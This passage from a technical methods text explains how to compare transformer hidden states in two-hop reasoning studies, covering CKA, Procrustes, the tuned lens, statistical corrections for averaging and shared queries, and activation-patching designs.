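Those examples should contain new entities, not just new queries. In the r1–e2 comparison, the causal mask makes the atomic state for "Lennon" the same whatever relation follows. If Lennon appears in both the training and test queries, the map may have learned only where to send that one vector. Good prediction for unseen entities is evidence of a general conversion between formats.

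The 2,000 entities in Zhang and colleagues' symbolic world are enough for this test. A researcher could fit the map on 1,600 and score it on 400. But Llama 3 8B has states of 4,096 numbers, and Liu and colleagues had only 609 correct two-hop cases, so an unrestricted map would fit all of them perfectly. A researcher could instead penalise large weights (ridge regression), reduce the states to a few principal components first, or fit the map on a much larger set of entity names.

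Even a map that predicts unseen entities could perform part of the second hop as well as convert the format. Research on model stitching, which connects parts of two networks through a fitted map, faces the same difficulty. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) requires the map to be flexible enough to align the layers without adding capacity beyond that of the parts it joins.

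*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts fitting a map directly to the target states with fitting it to task performance. Direct matching is the better choice here because a map trained to make the model answer "Ono" could send Lennon's state to any vector that produces that answer, even one that encodes Ono instead of Lennon. Zhang and colleagues also use direct linear fits, but to predict the last layer from earlier ones within the same run.

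### Procrustes and CKA

Orthogonal Procrustes is a stricter alternative that allows only rotations and reflections. It finds the orthogonal matrix R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖². After centring X and Y and scaling each to a total length of 1, the similarity is

s = sum of the singular values of XᵀY

and the squared distance is 2 − 2s. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) uses this distance after the same preparation. It ignores rotation, reflection, overall scale and any constant offset, but not unequal stretching. A small distance also says something about information: *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that it limits how much the results of linear decoding can differ on average.

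Centred kernel alignment (CKA) ignores the same changes but doesn't fit a map. Kornblith and colleagues give the linear version as

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of squared entries. An equivalent calculation starts with a table for each run that contains the dot product of every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine between the two tables.

The next table compares the measures on four entities. Their states in the atomic facts are Lennon (1, 1), Bowie (−1, 1), Dylan (−1, −1) and Joplin (1, −1). Each row changes the states in the queries.

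| Change in the query | Average cosine | Linear R² | Procrustes s | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quarter turn | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First coordinate multiplied by 3 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| (10, 0) added to every state | 0.07 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The quarter turn moves Lennon to (−1, 1), which is Bowie's original state, moves Bowie to Dylan's, and so on round the square. The same row therefore also describes a model that uses the original format but retrieves the wrong entity every time. In both cases, the cosine is 0 and the other three measures are 1. Holding out one entity doesn't reveal the error in this example, because the map determined by the other three predicts the fourth correctly.

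Real entities rarely form such a neat square, but random symbolic entities can cause a similar problem. If their states all have the same length and are at right angles to one another, the dot product between the states of any two different entities is 0. Pairing the entities wrongly then leaves the table of dot products unchanged, so CKA is 1 whether the pairing is right or wrong.

CKA compares sets of inputs and is undefined for a single pair of states, because centring one input leaves only zeros. With two distinct inputs, CKA is always 1, because each centred set consists of a vector and its opposite. On larger sets, it can show that Lennon and Bowie are about as similar in one run as in the other, but it doesn't compare Lennon's state in the query with Lennon's state in the atomic fact. A researcher can therefore compute CKA for all correct cases and for all incorrect cases, but can't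 use it to test whether one query matched its fact.

### Reliability of the set-based measures

Like the linear fit, CKA and Procrustes give positive scores to unrelated states. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this baseline grows with the ratio of width to the number of examples. For independent random states, CKA is about d/(n + d), where d is the width and n is the number of examples. At a width of 768, CKA is about 0.28 with 2,000 examples and 0.79 with 200.

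Searching a whole matrix for its highest cell, out of 81 in an eight-layer model, adds a further bias because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than their average. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairs many times and repeating the entire procedure each time, including the search for the maximum. The actual maximum counts as evidence only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. When they applied this correction to earlier claims that vision and language models converge as they grow, the trend in measures such as CKA largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained. At r2, the shuffle should exchange only queries with the same relation, or the shared relation token could still produce a significant result.

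CKA itself also has corrected estimators. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposes one, and *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) adds a correction for recording only some of the neurons. The second correction matters more for brain recordings than for hidden states, where every coordinate is available. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) replaces CKA's normalised score with a distance whose error bounds don't depend on dimension.

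A low CKA is hard to interpret even after correcting for bias. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports that moving 2% of the points far enough reduced CKA to nearly zero, even though the other 98% were identical. A few states with very large norms can dominate the table of dot products, so the first token's massive activations are a particular risk. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari et al. (2023) changed CKA values in many cases without substantially changing the models' behavior.

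A high CKA is more informative than a low one, once chance has been ruled out. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that unequal scaling and duplicated features can lower CKA even when a linear map connects the representations. It also shows that a high CKA implies high similarity under Procrustes with rescaling and under ridge regression.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens converts each layer's states into the format of the final layer. The logit lens decodes a hidden state h directly with the model's output weights W_U, whereas the tuned lens first applies a learned map for that layer:

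scores = W_U(A_l h + b_l)

A_l and b_l are trained to make the resulting prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, but the tuned lens did. This suggests that the format can change considerably between layers. To compare two layers, a researcher can convert both states and take the cosine of the results.

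*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trains a single sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks states down into a set of learned features, on all layers of several Pythia language models. If the layers differ mainly in format, converting the states with the tuned lens first should make many more features active at several layers. Heat maps showed only a modest increase in such features, and a summary over many tokens showed a decrease. A change of format that the tuned lens can correct therefore does not explain most of the difference between layers in those models.

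For two-hop questions, the tuned lens has a more basic problem: it ignores whatever does not help predict the final output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, warns that it can obscure intermediate steps and skips them more readily than the logit lens. At r2, both inputs lead to Ono, so converting the states towards the final prediction increases the similarity that comes from the shared answer. In the r1–e2 comparison, the conversion can remove a real match. At r1 the model predicts "Lennon", but at the token "Lennon" it predicts whatever usually comes next, so the tuned lens would convert identical representations of Lennon at different layers into different predictions.

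### Choosing a measure

A test for shared format should compare the cosine similarity of the uncorrected states with that of mismatched pairs. Fitting a map between the layers first would hide the differences in format that the test is meant to detect. This matters especially in a looped model, where the second pass has to use the same weights and can't first undo a rotation.

To test whether two layers share information, one can fit a linear map from one layer to the other and score it on unseen entities, with a shuffled pairing as the control. Procrustes, scored the same way, tests whether a rotation is enough. CKA answers the narrower question of whether a large set of entities has the same arrangement in both runs. The tuned lens is useful for following the model's prediction, but not for comparing representations of the bridge entity. If the cosine similarity is low but the linear map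 predicts unseen entities well, the two layers share information in different formats. If both scores are low, the information may still be present in a form that a linear map can't recover.

None of these measures can establish shared computation, which requires changing a state and observing the answer.

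## Averaging over instances

Zhang and colleagues' heat maps are averages over thousands of matched pairs. Averaging reduces noise but hides differences between pairs. A cell averages 0.50 if every pair scores 0.50, but also if half of the pairs score 0.95 and the other half score 0.05. The split would suggest that the model finds the bridge entity for some queries and recalls a memorised answer for others, while uniform scores would suggest that it treats all queries alike and that their hidden states only partly match those of the atomic facts.

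### Showing the spread

The standard deviation separates these two cases, since it is 0.45 for the split scores and 0 for the uniform ones. A histogram shows more detail, but 81 histograms are hard to read. Maps of the 10th and 90th percentiles beside the map of averages are a good compromise, with histograms for the few cells that matter.

An average map can also show a pattern that no individual pair has. Suppose half of the pairs match along a diagonal displaced by three layers, and the other half along one displaced by five. Each pair has a similarity of 0.9 on its own diagonal, 0.7 one layer away and 0.5 two layers away. The average is then 0.7 at displacements of three, four and five, which looks like a broad match centred on four. Recording the displacement at which each pair has its highest similarity would reveal the two groups.

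Mixtures like this seem to occur in language models. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave Llama 3 3B two-step tasks such as naming the birth year of a film's director. They decoded the hidden states with the logit lens and scored each example by the best rank the intermediate result reached at any layer, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. Among examples where the model got both the single steps and the two-step question right, 82% scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

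This scale exaggerates the gap, because only ranks 3 to 10 fall between the two groups. But the tasks also differed sharply. The intermediate result was visible in nearly every example of translating a word's antonym into Spanish and in almost none of the examples about directors' birth years, so an average over both tasks would not describe either one.

### Splitting by relation, answer and training set

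Separate maps for each relation would show differences of this kind. Separate maps for correct and incorrect answers are also useful, but they can mislead if they mix relations. Suppose the model answers 90 of 100 queries about spouses correctly and 10 of 100 about birthplaces. Every spouse query has a similarity of 0.8 and every birthplace query 0.2, whether or not the answer is correct. The average similarity is then 0.74 for correct answers and 0.26 for incorrect ones, although similarity does not depend on correctness within either relation.

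Khandelwal and Pavlick's results give a reason to be cautious about averaging over instances. When all tasks were pooled, the intermediate result was much clearer when the model answered correctly. But a task's accuracy was only weakly related to how visible its intermediate results were (r² = 0.22), and they found little evidence of a causal link.

Splitting the instances by whether the model answered correctly is more informative for the r2–r2 comparison than for the r1–e2 comparison. The r1–e2 matrix doesn't depend on r2, so the same matrix can appear in both the correct and the incorrect group.

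Train-II and Test-II queries also need separate maps, since the model may have memorised the Train-II answers. Even within one set, the model learns some queries earlier than others. At a checkpoint with about 50% accuracy, Ye and colleagues grouped the test queries by how often their second-hop fact had served as a second hop in training, and accuracy was higher for the more frequent facts. A matrix averaged over all queries at such a checkpoint mixes those the model has learned to answer with those it hasn't. Averaging within frequency groups separates them better.

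### The mean of cosines and the cosine of means

A researcher can take the cosine for each pair and average the results, or average the states first and take a single cosine. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) describes both approaches in research on how words change meaning. One measure averages the cosine distance over all pairs of usages from two periods, and another compares the mean vectors of the two periods. A rare new sense has little effect on the average over pairs because the bulk of the usages dominates it. Comparing the means reduces each period to one point, which can hide a change in a single sense.

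In tests with an encoder trained for the task, the two measures correlated about equally well with human ratings (0.635 and 0.643). For hidden states, however, they can give very different results.

Suppose every state is the sum of a common part of length 1 and its own part of length 2, with all these parts at right angles to one another. For any atomic fact and any query, the dot product is 1 and both squared lengths are 1 + 4 = 5, so the cosine is 0.2. Now average the states of 100 atomic facts, and separately those of 100 queries. The common part keeps its length of 1, but the individual parts point in different directions and mostly cancel. The squared length of their average is 4/100 = 0.04. The cosine between the two averages is therefore

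1 / (1 + 0.04) = 0.96

With N instances, the cosine similarity between the averaged hidden states is 1 / (1 + 4/N), which gives 0.71 for ten instances and 0.996 for a thousand. The similarity grows with the sample size even though no individual pair of hidden states has become more alike.

The cosine of means also fails to detect a real match. If each query had the same state as its own atomic fact, every matched pair would score 1 instead of 0.2, but the cosine of means would rise only from 0.96 to 1.

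The fully shuffled baseline equals the dot product a · b, where a and b are the mean states after scaling each state to length 1. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) uses the same identity to save computation. The cosine of the means is a · b divided by ‖a‖ ‖b‖. In the example, a · b is 0.2 and both lengths are √0.208, so the cosine is 0.96. The more the states vary, the shorter their mean is and the more the division inflates the result.

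Neither number is the score for matched pairs, which a test of reuse has to average pair by pair.

The cosine of means suits questions about what a group of states has in common. Zhang and colleagues used it to study how their ordinary transformer arranges entities. They averaged the layer-5 states at r1 over the ID facts that lead to each entity, then compared the averages of different entities. The averages were more similar when the entities shared more of the entities and relations leading to them, or more of the entities they led to. Sharing outgoing relations made almost no difference, and the similarities in that comparison stayed close to 0. Averaging would have magnified any component common to all entities, so these values suggest that any such component is small at r1 in layer 5.

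### Comparing a state with its own group's mean

Some studies compare each state with the mean of its group (the centroid). If that mean includes the state itself, the cosine similarity is positive even when the states are unrelated.

Take n vectors v1 to vn of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Their mean is m = (v1 + … + vn)/n. The dot product of v1 with m is 1/n, because only the term containing v1 contributes. The squared length of m is n × 1/n² = 1/n, so its length is 1/√n. The cosine is therefore

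(1/n) / (1/√n) = 1/√n

Four vectors of equal length at right angles to each other each have a cosine of 0.5 with their mean. A fifth vector at right angles to all four has a cosine of 0 with that mean. These scores would suggest that the first four vectors form a cluster that excludes the fifth, although all five are equally unrelated.

Ye and colleagues scored ID and OOD states by their cosine similarity to the mean of the ID states. Their definition includes each ID state in that mean, which raises the ID scores. In their data, an entity is the answer to about 20 atomic facts, of which about 19 are ID. Even with no clustering, the ID states would score about 1/√19, or 0.23, and the OOD states would score about 0.

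The bias shrinks as the states cluster more tightly. If 19 states have a cosine of 0.9 with one another, each has a cosine of 0.951 with their centroid, while an outside state that has a cosine of 0.9 with each of them has a cosine of 0.946 with the centroid. The bias can therefore explain a gap between ID and OOD scores when the states are scattered, but it can't explain a high OOD score.

The remedy is to compute a separate centroid for each ID state from the other ID states. For each OOD state, leaving one random ID state out of the centroid keeps the centroids the same size. In *Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognise voices and similarly removed each recording from its own speaker's centroid, which made training more stable and helped to avoid trivial solutions. They used ten recordings per speaker, so the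 floor would otherwise have been 0.32.

Neuroscientists encounter the same bias when they compare one person's brain data with a group average. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* reports the comparison with the individual included in the average, as an upper bound, and with the individual left out, as a lower bound. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* also states that the leave-one-out estimate should be slightly too low. Reporting both versions shows how much including the individual changes the result.

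In two-hop data, duplicates can make the correction ineffective. Queries that share e1 and r1 have the same state at r1, and with 273,600 Train-II queries and 38,000 ID facts, each first hop occurs about seven times on average. If a centroid contains seven copies each of 19 unrelated states, leaving out one copy lowers that state's score only from 0.23 to 0.20, because six copies remain. The researcher has to leave out all the copies, or include each first hop only once.

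A centroid score isn't comparable with an average over pairs, even after this correction. If every pair of states has a cosine of 0.5, a state left out of the centroid still has a cosine of about 0.69 with it, because averaging cancels some of the differences among the other states. Ye and colleagues describe their ID score as similarity to a centroid for two-hop queries but as similarity among the states for three-hop queries, and the two calculations would give different numbers.

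### Queries that share facts

Many of the 3,000 queries in Zhang and colleagues' Test-IO set share a second hop, because the second hops come from at most 2,000 OOD facts, so the queries are not all independent observations. In the r1–e2 comparison, the 273,600 Train-II queries produce at most 38,000 different matrices, one for each first hop.

Pseudoreplication means treating dependent observations as independent, which makes results look more precise than they are. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

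A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language-model tests, estimates the effect on the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

The design effect is 1 + (n̄ − 1)ρ, where n̄ is the average number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. The standard error grows by its square root. If OOD facts are a random 5% of all facts, about 1,280 of the 2,000 entities have an outgoing OOD fact and can be the bridge in a Test-IO query, which gives an average of at least 2.3 queries per bridge entity. At 2.3 queries per entity and a ρ of 0.5, the standard error is about 29% larger than for independent queries. The full Train-II set has about 137 queries per bridge entity, so even if ρ is 0.1, its 273,600 queries give the same precision as fewer than 19,000 independent ones.

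Miller (2024) measured such effects on language model tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large after accounting for shared passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. The size of the correction has to be measured because it depends on how similar the scores within a group are.

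The bridge entity is the natural group for two-hop queries. Queries with the same second-hop fact share it, and so do queries with the same first hop. Grouping by entity therefore covers both kinds of overlap. To get an interval, a researcher can use a bootstrap that resamples whole groups, the method implemented in the software library *evalci* (2026):

1. Draw bridge entities at random with replacement, as many as there are in the data.
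2. Include all queries of each entity drawn, as many times as it was drawn.
3. Recompute the matched average, the mismatched average and their difference in every cell.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results for each cell.

An entity drawn twice must not be paired with itself as a mismatch, or the baseline will contain real matches. The difference between matched and mismatched similarity should be computed within each query before averaging. Miller shows, for comparisons between two models, that paired differences have a smaller standard error when the two scores are positively correlated.

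Queries with different bridge entities can still share the relation r2, which affects the r2–r2 comparison. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had a similar overlap, with up to 2,700 invented people answering 116 survey questions, and used standard errors that allow for both repeated people and repeated questions. The large effects remained significant, but several small ones did not. For two-hop queries, a simpler check is to run the bootstrap once by entity and once by relation, and report the wider interval.

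None of these methods works well with few groups. Suppose two facts supply two queries each, with scores of 0.9 and 0.9 for the first fact and 0.5 and 0.5 for the second. Treating the queries as independent gives a standard error of 0.12, and Miller's formula for grouped data gives 0.15. But if each fact counts as one independent value, the standard error is 0.20. *GYROval* reports that about 50 groups is the usual minimum. For smaller samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

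The bootstrap measures only the variation due to the choice of queries. Another training run of the same architecture could produce a different matrix, and measuring how much the matrix varies between runs would require training several models. Zhang and colleagues' looped model took 87 hours to train on four processors, so repeating the run is feasible but takes a lot of compute.

### Frequent entities

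Shared entities affect the average as well as its precision. Suppose one entity is the bridge in 900 queries that all score 0.9, and 100 other entities are each the bridge in one query that scores 0.3. The average over queries is 0.84, but the average over entities is 0.31. The average over queries describes the model's behaviour on this dataset, while the average over entities describes a typical entity. If the two averages differ much, the researcher should report both.

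In the symbolic world, this is a minor problem because the number of facts leading to each entity is usually close to 20. Links are less even in the dataset that Zhang and colleagues also built from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts. They chose the 100 people with the best balance of many incoming and outgoing links and added their neighbours. This dataset has 14,995 entities but only 16,184 facts, so most entities have few links and a large share of the two-hop queries probably passes through a small number of hubs. It limits how often one answer can occur for a given pair of relations, but not how often one entity can serve as the bridge, so a matrix averaged over these queries could mostly describe the hubs.

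### Choosing a cell after seeing the map

An eight-layer model gives 81 cells per map, so the eight maps that Zhang and colleagues show, covering two models, two positions and two query sets, contain 648 cells. Picking the highest cell and then testing it on the same data overstates the result. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* gives an example from neuroscience, in which researchers chose the time windows to analyse after inspecting their recordings.

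Selecting the highest-scoring cell inflates its score more when the sample is small. If scores in a cell have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their mean is 0.002 for 3,000 independent pairs and 0.018 for 30. If 81 independent cells all have the same true value, the highest observed mean is on average about 2.4 standard errors above it. That is less than 0.005 with 3,000 pairs and about 0.04 with 30. Selection therefore can't produce a large difference in a big symbolic dataset, but it can produce a small one in a study with a few dozen English prompts.

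The simplest solution is to choose the cells in advance. In a looped eight-layer model, these are the five cells of the displaced diagonal, from (0, 4) to (4, 8). Averaging them gives one number without a search. Singling out (1, 5) afterwards because it is the highest is still selection, but from five cells instead of 81.

Without a prediction, the researcher can choose the cell using half of the bridge entities and measure the similarity there on the other half. Splitting by query isn't enough, because the same entity could then appear in both halves.

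A permutation test like that of Gröger and colleagues needs no such split. It compares the highest cell in the real matrix with the highest cell in each shuffled matrix. Cells with more random variation would otherwise dominate the maximum, so the researcher first expresses each cell's score as the number of standard deviations above that cell's average across the shuffles. If 4 of 999 shuffles produce a maximum at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. Studies that compare similarity tables from brains and models also use randomisation tests. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, for example, shuffles the stimulus labels.

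The shuffle has to preserve the groups. In the r1–e2 comparison, all queries with the same bridge entity should receive the same replacement entity. In the r2–r2 comparison, all queries that share a second-hop fact should receive the same replacement fact, with the same relation as the original. Zhang and colleagues' data have about ten OOD facts per relation, which leaves enough alternatives.

Using the maximum also accounts for the similarity between neighbouring cells. Dividing the significance level by 81 would treat the cells as 81 separate tests and usually be too strict. If a researcher inspects several maps, the test should take the maximum over all of them. Likewise, when *evalci* compares language models, it corrects for every comparison made, not only those a user might want to report.

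### A template for reporting

The table lists what a reader needs to judge an averaged matrix. The results in the last column are invented and are for one cell of an r2–r2 matrix. Miller recommends giving the number of groups next to the number of questions, as in the first row.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | queries, second-hop facts and bridge entities | 3,000 queries, 1,550 facts, 1,100 entities |
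| Averaging | cosine per pair or cosine of means, and the weighting | cosine per pair; 0.81 over queries, 0.79 over entities |
| Baseline | type of mismatched pair and its average | same relation and answer, another entity; 0.42 |
| Difference | matched minus mismatched, with an interval | 0.39 (0.35 to 0.43), resampled by entity |
| Spread | 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of matched pairs | 0.35, 0.88, 0.95 |
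| Splits | averages by answer, relation and query set | correct 0.86 (2,500 queries), incorrect 0.56 (500) |
| Choice of cell | named in advance, held-out data or permutation test | (1, 5), named in advance because of shared weights |
| Centroids, if used | size, and whether each state was left out of its own | not used |
| Training runs | number of models and the result for each | three; 0.81, 0.77 and 0.84 |

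Publishing the matrix for every pair would let readers make other splits. With 3,000 queries and 81 cells per matrix, that is only 243,000 numbers per comparison.

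## Testing reuse by swapping hidden states

To find out what a model does with its hidden states, a researcher has to change one and observe the answer, because a similarity matrix shows only how similar the states are. The usual method is activation patching, in which the researcher saves a hidden state while the model processes one input, then substitutes it for another state while the model processes a second input.

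### Why similarity does not show use

Later layers may respond to only a small part of a state, such as the part at r1 that identifies the bridge entity. Two states with a large common component can have a cosine of 0.95 even though one encodes Lennon and the other Bowie, which leads the model to different spouses. Two states that encode Lennon with the same vector can have a cosine of only 0.2 because the rest of each state is unrelated, yet both lead the model to Ono.

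A baseline of mismatched pairs would reveal the problem in both cases, but it can't show whether the later layers use the Lennon vector.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found intermediate results that a model represents but doesn't seem to use. Their small transformer produces six hidden "thought" vectors before it answers. In the two-hop task, it multiplies the first two of three numbers and adds 1, then multiplies the result by the third and adds 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 13 and the answer is 16. The intermediate result could be decoded at all six thought positions, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71.

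Liang and Pan then changed the second number, which made the answers wrong, and restored one hidden state at a time from the original run. Restoring the state after layer 2 at the marker that opens the thoughts corrected every answer. Restoring the first thought position corrected about 80% and the second about 70%, but restoring any later position corrected none. Restoring a later position left the wrong value in the earlier ones, so the answer evidently depends on the earlier positions and not on the copies at later positions.

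### The patching matrix

The same kind of test can be run for every cell of the r1–e2 matrix:

1. Choose a two-hop query, such as (*Imagine*, performer, spouse) → Ono, and a donor fact with the same relation but another entity, such as (Bowie, spouse) → Iman. The model should answer both correctly.
2. Run the donor fact and save the state at e2 ("Bowie") after layer i.
3. Run the query, replace the state at r1 ("performer") after layer j with the saved state, and let the remaining layers finish.
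4. Count a success only if the model now answers "Iman".
5. Repeat for every i and j and for many pairs. P[i, j] is the proportion of successes.

A change to any other answer doesn't count as evidence of reuse, because damaging the state would also change the answer. It is still worth recording how often the model keeps the original answer and how often it gives a third one.

P has the same rows and columns as the similarity matrix M, but the two matrices use different pairs of states. The swap puts Bowie's state where the model had represented Lennon, while the relevant cosine compares Bowie's state in the atomic fact with the state at r1 in a query that leads to Bowie, such as ("Heroes", performer, spouse), rather than with Lennon's state.

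In the symbolic world of Ye and colleagues, only one entity in ten has a fact with a given relation, which leaves about 200 possible donors for each query. A model that picked at random from the facts with the right relation would succeed about once in 200 attempts. For an eight-layer model and 3,000 pairs, the full matrix takes 243,000 runs, each on a three-token input.

The last column is always at chance because of the architecture. Attention in each layer reads the states from the layer below, so no layer can read the state at r1 after the last layer.

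The lower left of the matrix is also of limited interest. In cell (0, 0), the swap turns the input into *Imagine*, "Bowie", "spouse", and the model may answer the atomic fact and ignore the extra token. The same could happen in other cells where both i and j are low, since the model normally collects the entity in its early layers when it answers an atomic fact. The columns are informative where the query already holds its bridge entity and r2 has not read it yet. In the ordinary eight-layer transformer of Zhang and colleagues, r2 reads the entity in layers 6 to 8, so these are columns 5 to 7.

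In a looped eight-layer model, cell (0, 4) corresponds to inserting the embedding of "Bowie" just before the second pass. Fu and colleagues tested something close to this when they moved the state at r1 towards the bridge entity's embedding between passes, but they kept the same entity, so the right answer didn't change.

A swap at r2 is much less informative. The atomic fact's state at r2 contains the answer from about layer 5 onwards, so inserting it into the query would produce "Iman" without any second hop.

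### Controls

Inserting random noise of the same length as the donor state gives a baseline, since noise should almost never produce "Iman". If the model still answers "Ono" after noise replaces the state at r1, it must have another source for the answer, such as a memorised answer or an earlier copy of the bridge entity at r2. Zhang and colleagues include a noise control for this reason.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) patches hidden states from a run with written reasoning into a run that answers directly. When varying amounts of noise were added to the direction of the patched state, success in LLaMA 3.1 8B ranged from 100% down to 20.7%. Successes that remain under heavy noise probably don't depend on what the state encodes, which is a reason to report this kind of noise control in full.

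Noise is unlike any state the model produces, so it may disrupt the run more than a real state would. Another entity's state is a fairer control. If Dylan's state produces "Iman" as often as Bowie's does, the answer doesn't depend on the inserted entity. This control needs no extra runs, because the researcher can score each swap against the answer that a different entity implies.

A third control measures the highest success rate to expect by inserting the state at r1 from another two-hop query, saved after the same layer j. This state already has the right position and format. If this swap fails too, column j provides no evidence about the atomic fact's states. The ceiling also affects how to interpret partial success, since a 45% success rate is close to a ceiling of 50% but far below one of 100%.

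Comparing M and P gives four possible outcomes for each cell. "High" and "low" here refer to similarity relative to mismatched pairs.

| Similarity | Swap succeeds | Swap fails |
|---|---|---|
| High | The two runs share a format that later layers can use at this point | The states differ in the part that later layers read, or r2 has already received the original entity |
| Low | The states agree in the part that later layers read, or later layers can use two formats | The later layers can't use the atomic fact's format here, though both states may contain the entity |

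The ceiling control helps to interpret both kinds of failure. If swapping in the state from another query works where swapping in the atomic fact's state fails, r2 can still be redirected at that layer, and the difference must lie in the states. In that case, a failed swap despite high similarity means that cosine similarity didn't capture a difference that affects the model's output.

### How Ye and colleagues used swaps and cosines together

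Ye and colleagues swapped hidden states between two-hop queries to locate the bridge entity, then measured cosine similarity at that location. They trained an eight-layer GPT-2-type transformer on a symbolic world the same size as Zhang and colleagues', with 7.2 two-hop training queries for every in-distribution (ID) fact. Training lasted up to three weeks. The model first memorised its training queries, then learned to answer Test-II queries, and finally Test-OI queries.

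Cross-query semantic patching takes the donor state from a two-hop query, and the donor and target queries can end in different relations. For example, the donor could be (*Imagine*, performer, spouse) and the target ("Heroes", performer, birthplace), whose normal answer is London. If the donor's state at r1 encodes Lennon in a usable form, inserting it at r1 in the target should change the answer to Liverpool. That state can't encode the donor's own answer, Ono, because r1 comes before "spouse".

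After the memorisation phase, the swaps worked mainly at r1 in the middle layers. During memorisation, they almost never worked at any layer or position, even though Ye and colleagues could already decode the bridge entity at r1 after layer 5. They decoded it both directly with the output weights and by inserting the state into a random query and letting the remaining layers process it first.

| First hop and decoding method | Memorisation | Test-II learned | Test-OI learned |
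|---|---|---|---|
| ID, direct | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| OOD, direct | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| ID, after the remaining layers | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| OOD, after the remaining layers | 83.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The causal mask makes the 92.1% figure less surprising. The hidden state at r1 can't depend on later tokens, so training on the atomic fact (e1, r1) → e2 makes the bridge entity e2 decodable there, whether or not the model can use it for a second hop.

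Ye and colleagues also argue that decoding doesn't explain why Test-OI comes later than Test-II, because they see no significant difference between ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) first hops in the second phase. This matches the results of the second decoding method, where the gap is 1.3 percentage points. With direct decoding, the gap is 17.5 points and disappears in the phase when the model learns Test-OI. Direct decoding therefore tracks part of the progress on OOD first hops, although it doesn't predict the progress on ID ones.

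Another experiment separated decoding from use in the opposite direction by removing all the ID atomic facts from training while keeping the OOD facts and the two-hop queries. At first, the model could answer some of the missing atomic facts, but it lost this ability while its accuracy on Test-II continued to rise. The states at r1 evidently became more useful for the second hop as they became harder to decode. Such a state might also have a low cosine with the entity's embedding, since decoding relies on a dot product with the output weights.

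Ye and colleagues measured how consistently the model represents each entity by comparing the layer-5 states at r1 with the centroid of the entity's ID states. They call the average cosine similarity "ID Cohesion" when the states come from ID first hops and "OOD Alignment" when they come from OOD first hops. The centroid bias inflates ID Cohesion, but a constant bias wouldn't explain why ID Cohesion rises during training.

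Although the two scores rose along with accuracy on Test-II and Test-OI respectively, Ye and colleagues call this clustering necessary but not sufficient for generalisation. The model has to form a consistent representation of Lennon and also learn how to get from that representation to his spouse. The small model could have learned both at the same time, so the matching curves don't distinguish between the two.

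In a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, ID Cohesion settled early, while accuracy on Test-II rose only gradually. The evidence from three-hop queries is less clear. According to the paper's main text, clustering came first there too, but the appendix describes cohesion and accuracy as rising together. The claim that clustering is insufficient therefore rests mainly on the larger model's results.

Test-OI is a better test of the other half of the claim. By the time the model learns these queries, it can already perform their second hops, so the remaining difficulty should be representing the bridge entity. As expected, accuracy followed OOD Alignment closely, even in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where both fluctuated a great deal.

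Ye and colleagues also varied the proportion of OOD facts. With 20% OOD facts, OOD Alignment and Test-OI accuracy both rose. With 50% or 70%, both stayed low, although the model still learned Test-II. These results are consistent with the claim that clustering is necessary, but they don't prove it, because changing the training data can affect more than the clusters. A more direct test would be to scatter the states of a trained model without removing the bridge entity and check whether accuracy falls.

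### Patching between layers in large language models

In each swap, Ye and colleagues took the state from one layer and inserted it at the same layer. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) had already tried many pairs of layers in *Patchscopes*, testing large language models on multi-hop questions such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". They saved the state at the end of the question, where the model has read the full description of the company, and inserted it at the "of" after "CEO". They also blocked attention between the two parts of the question, so that the model could identify the company only from the inserted state.

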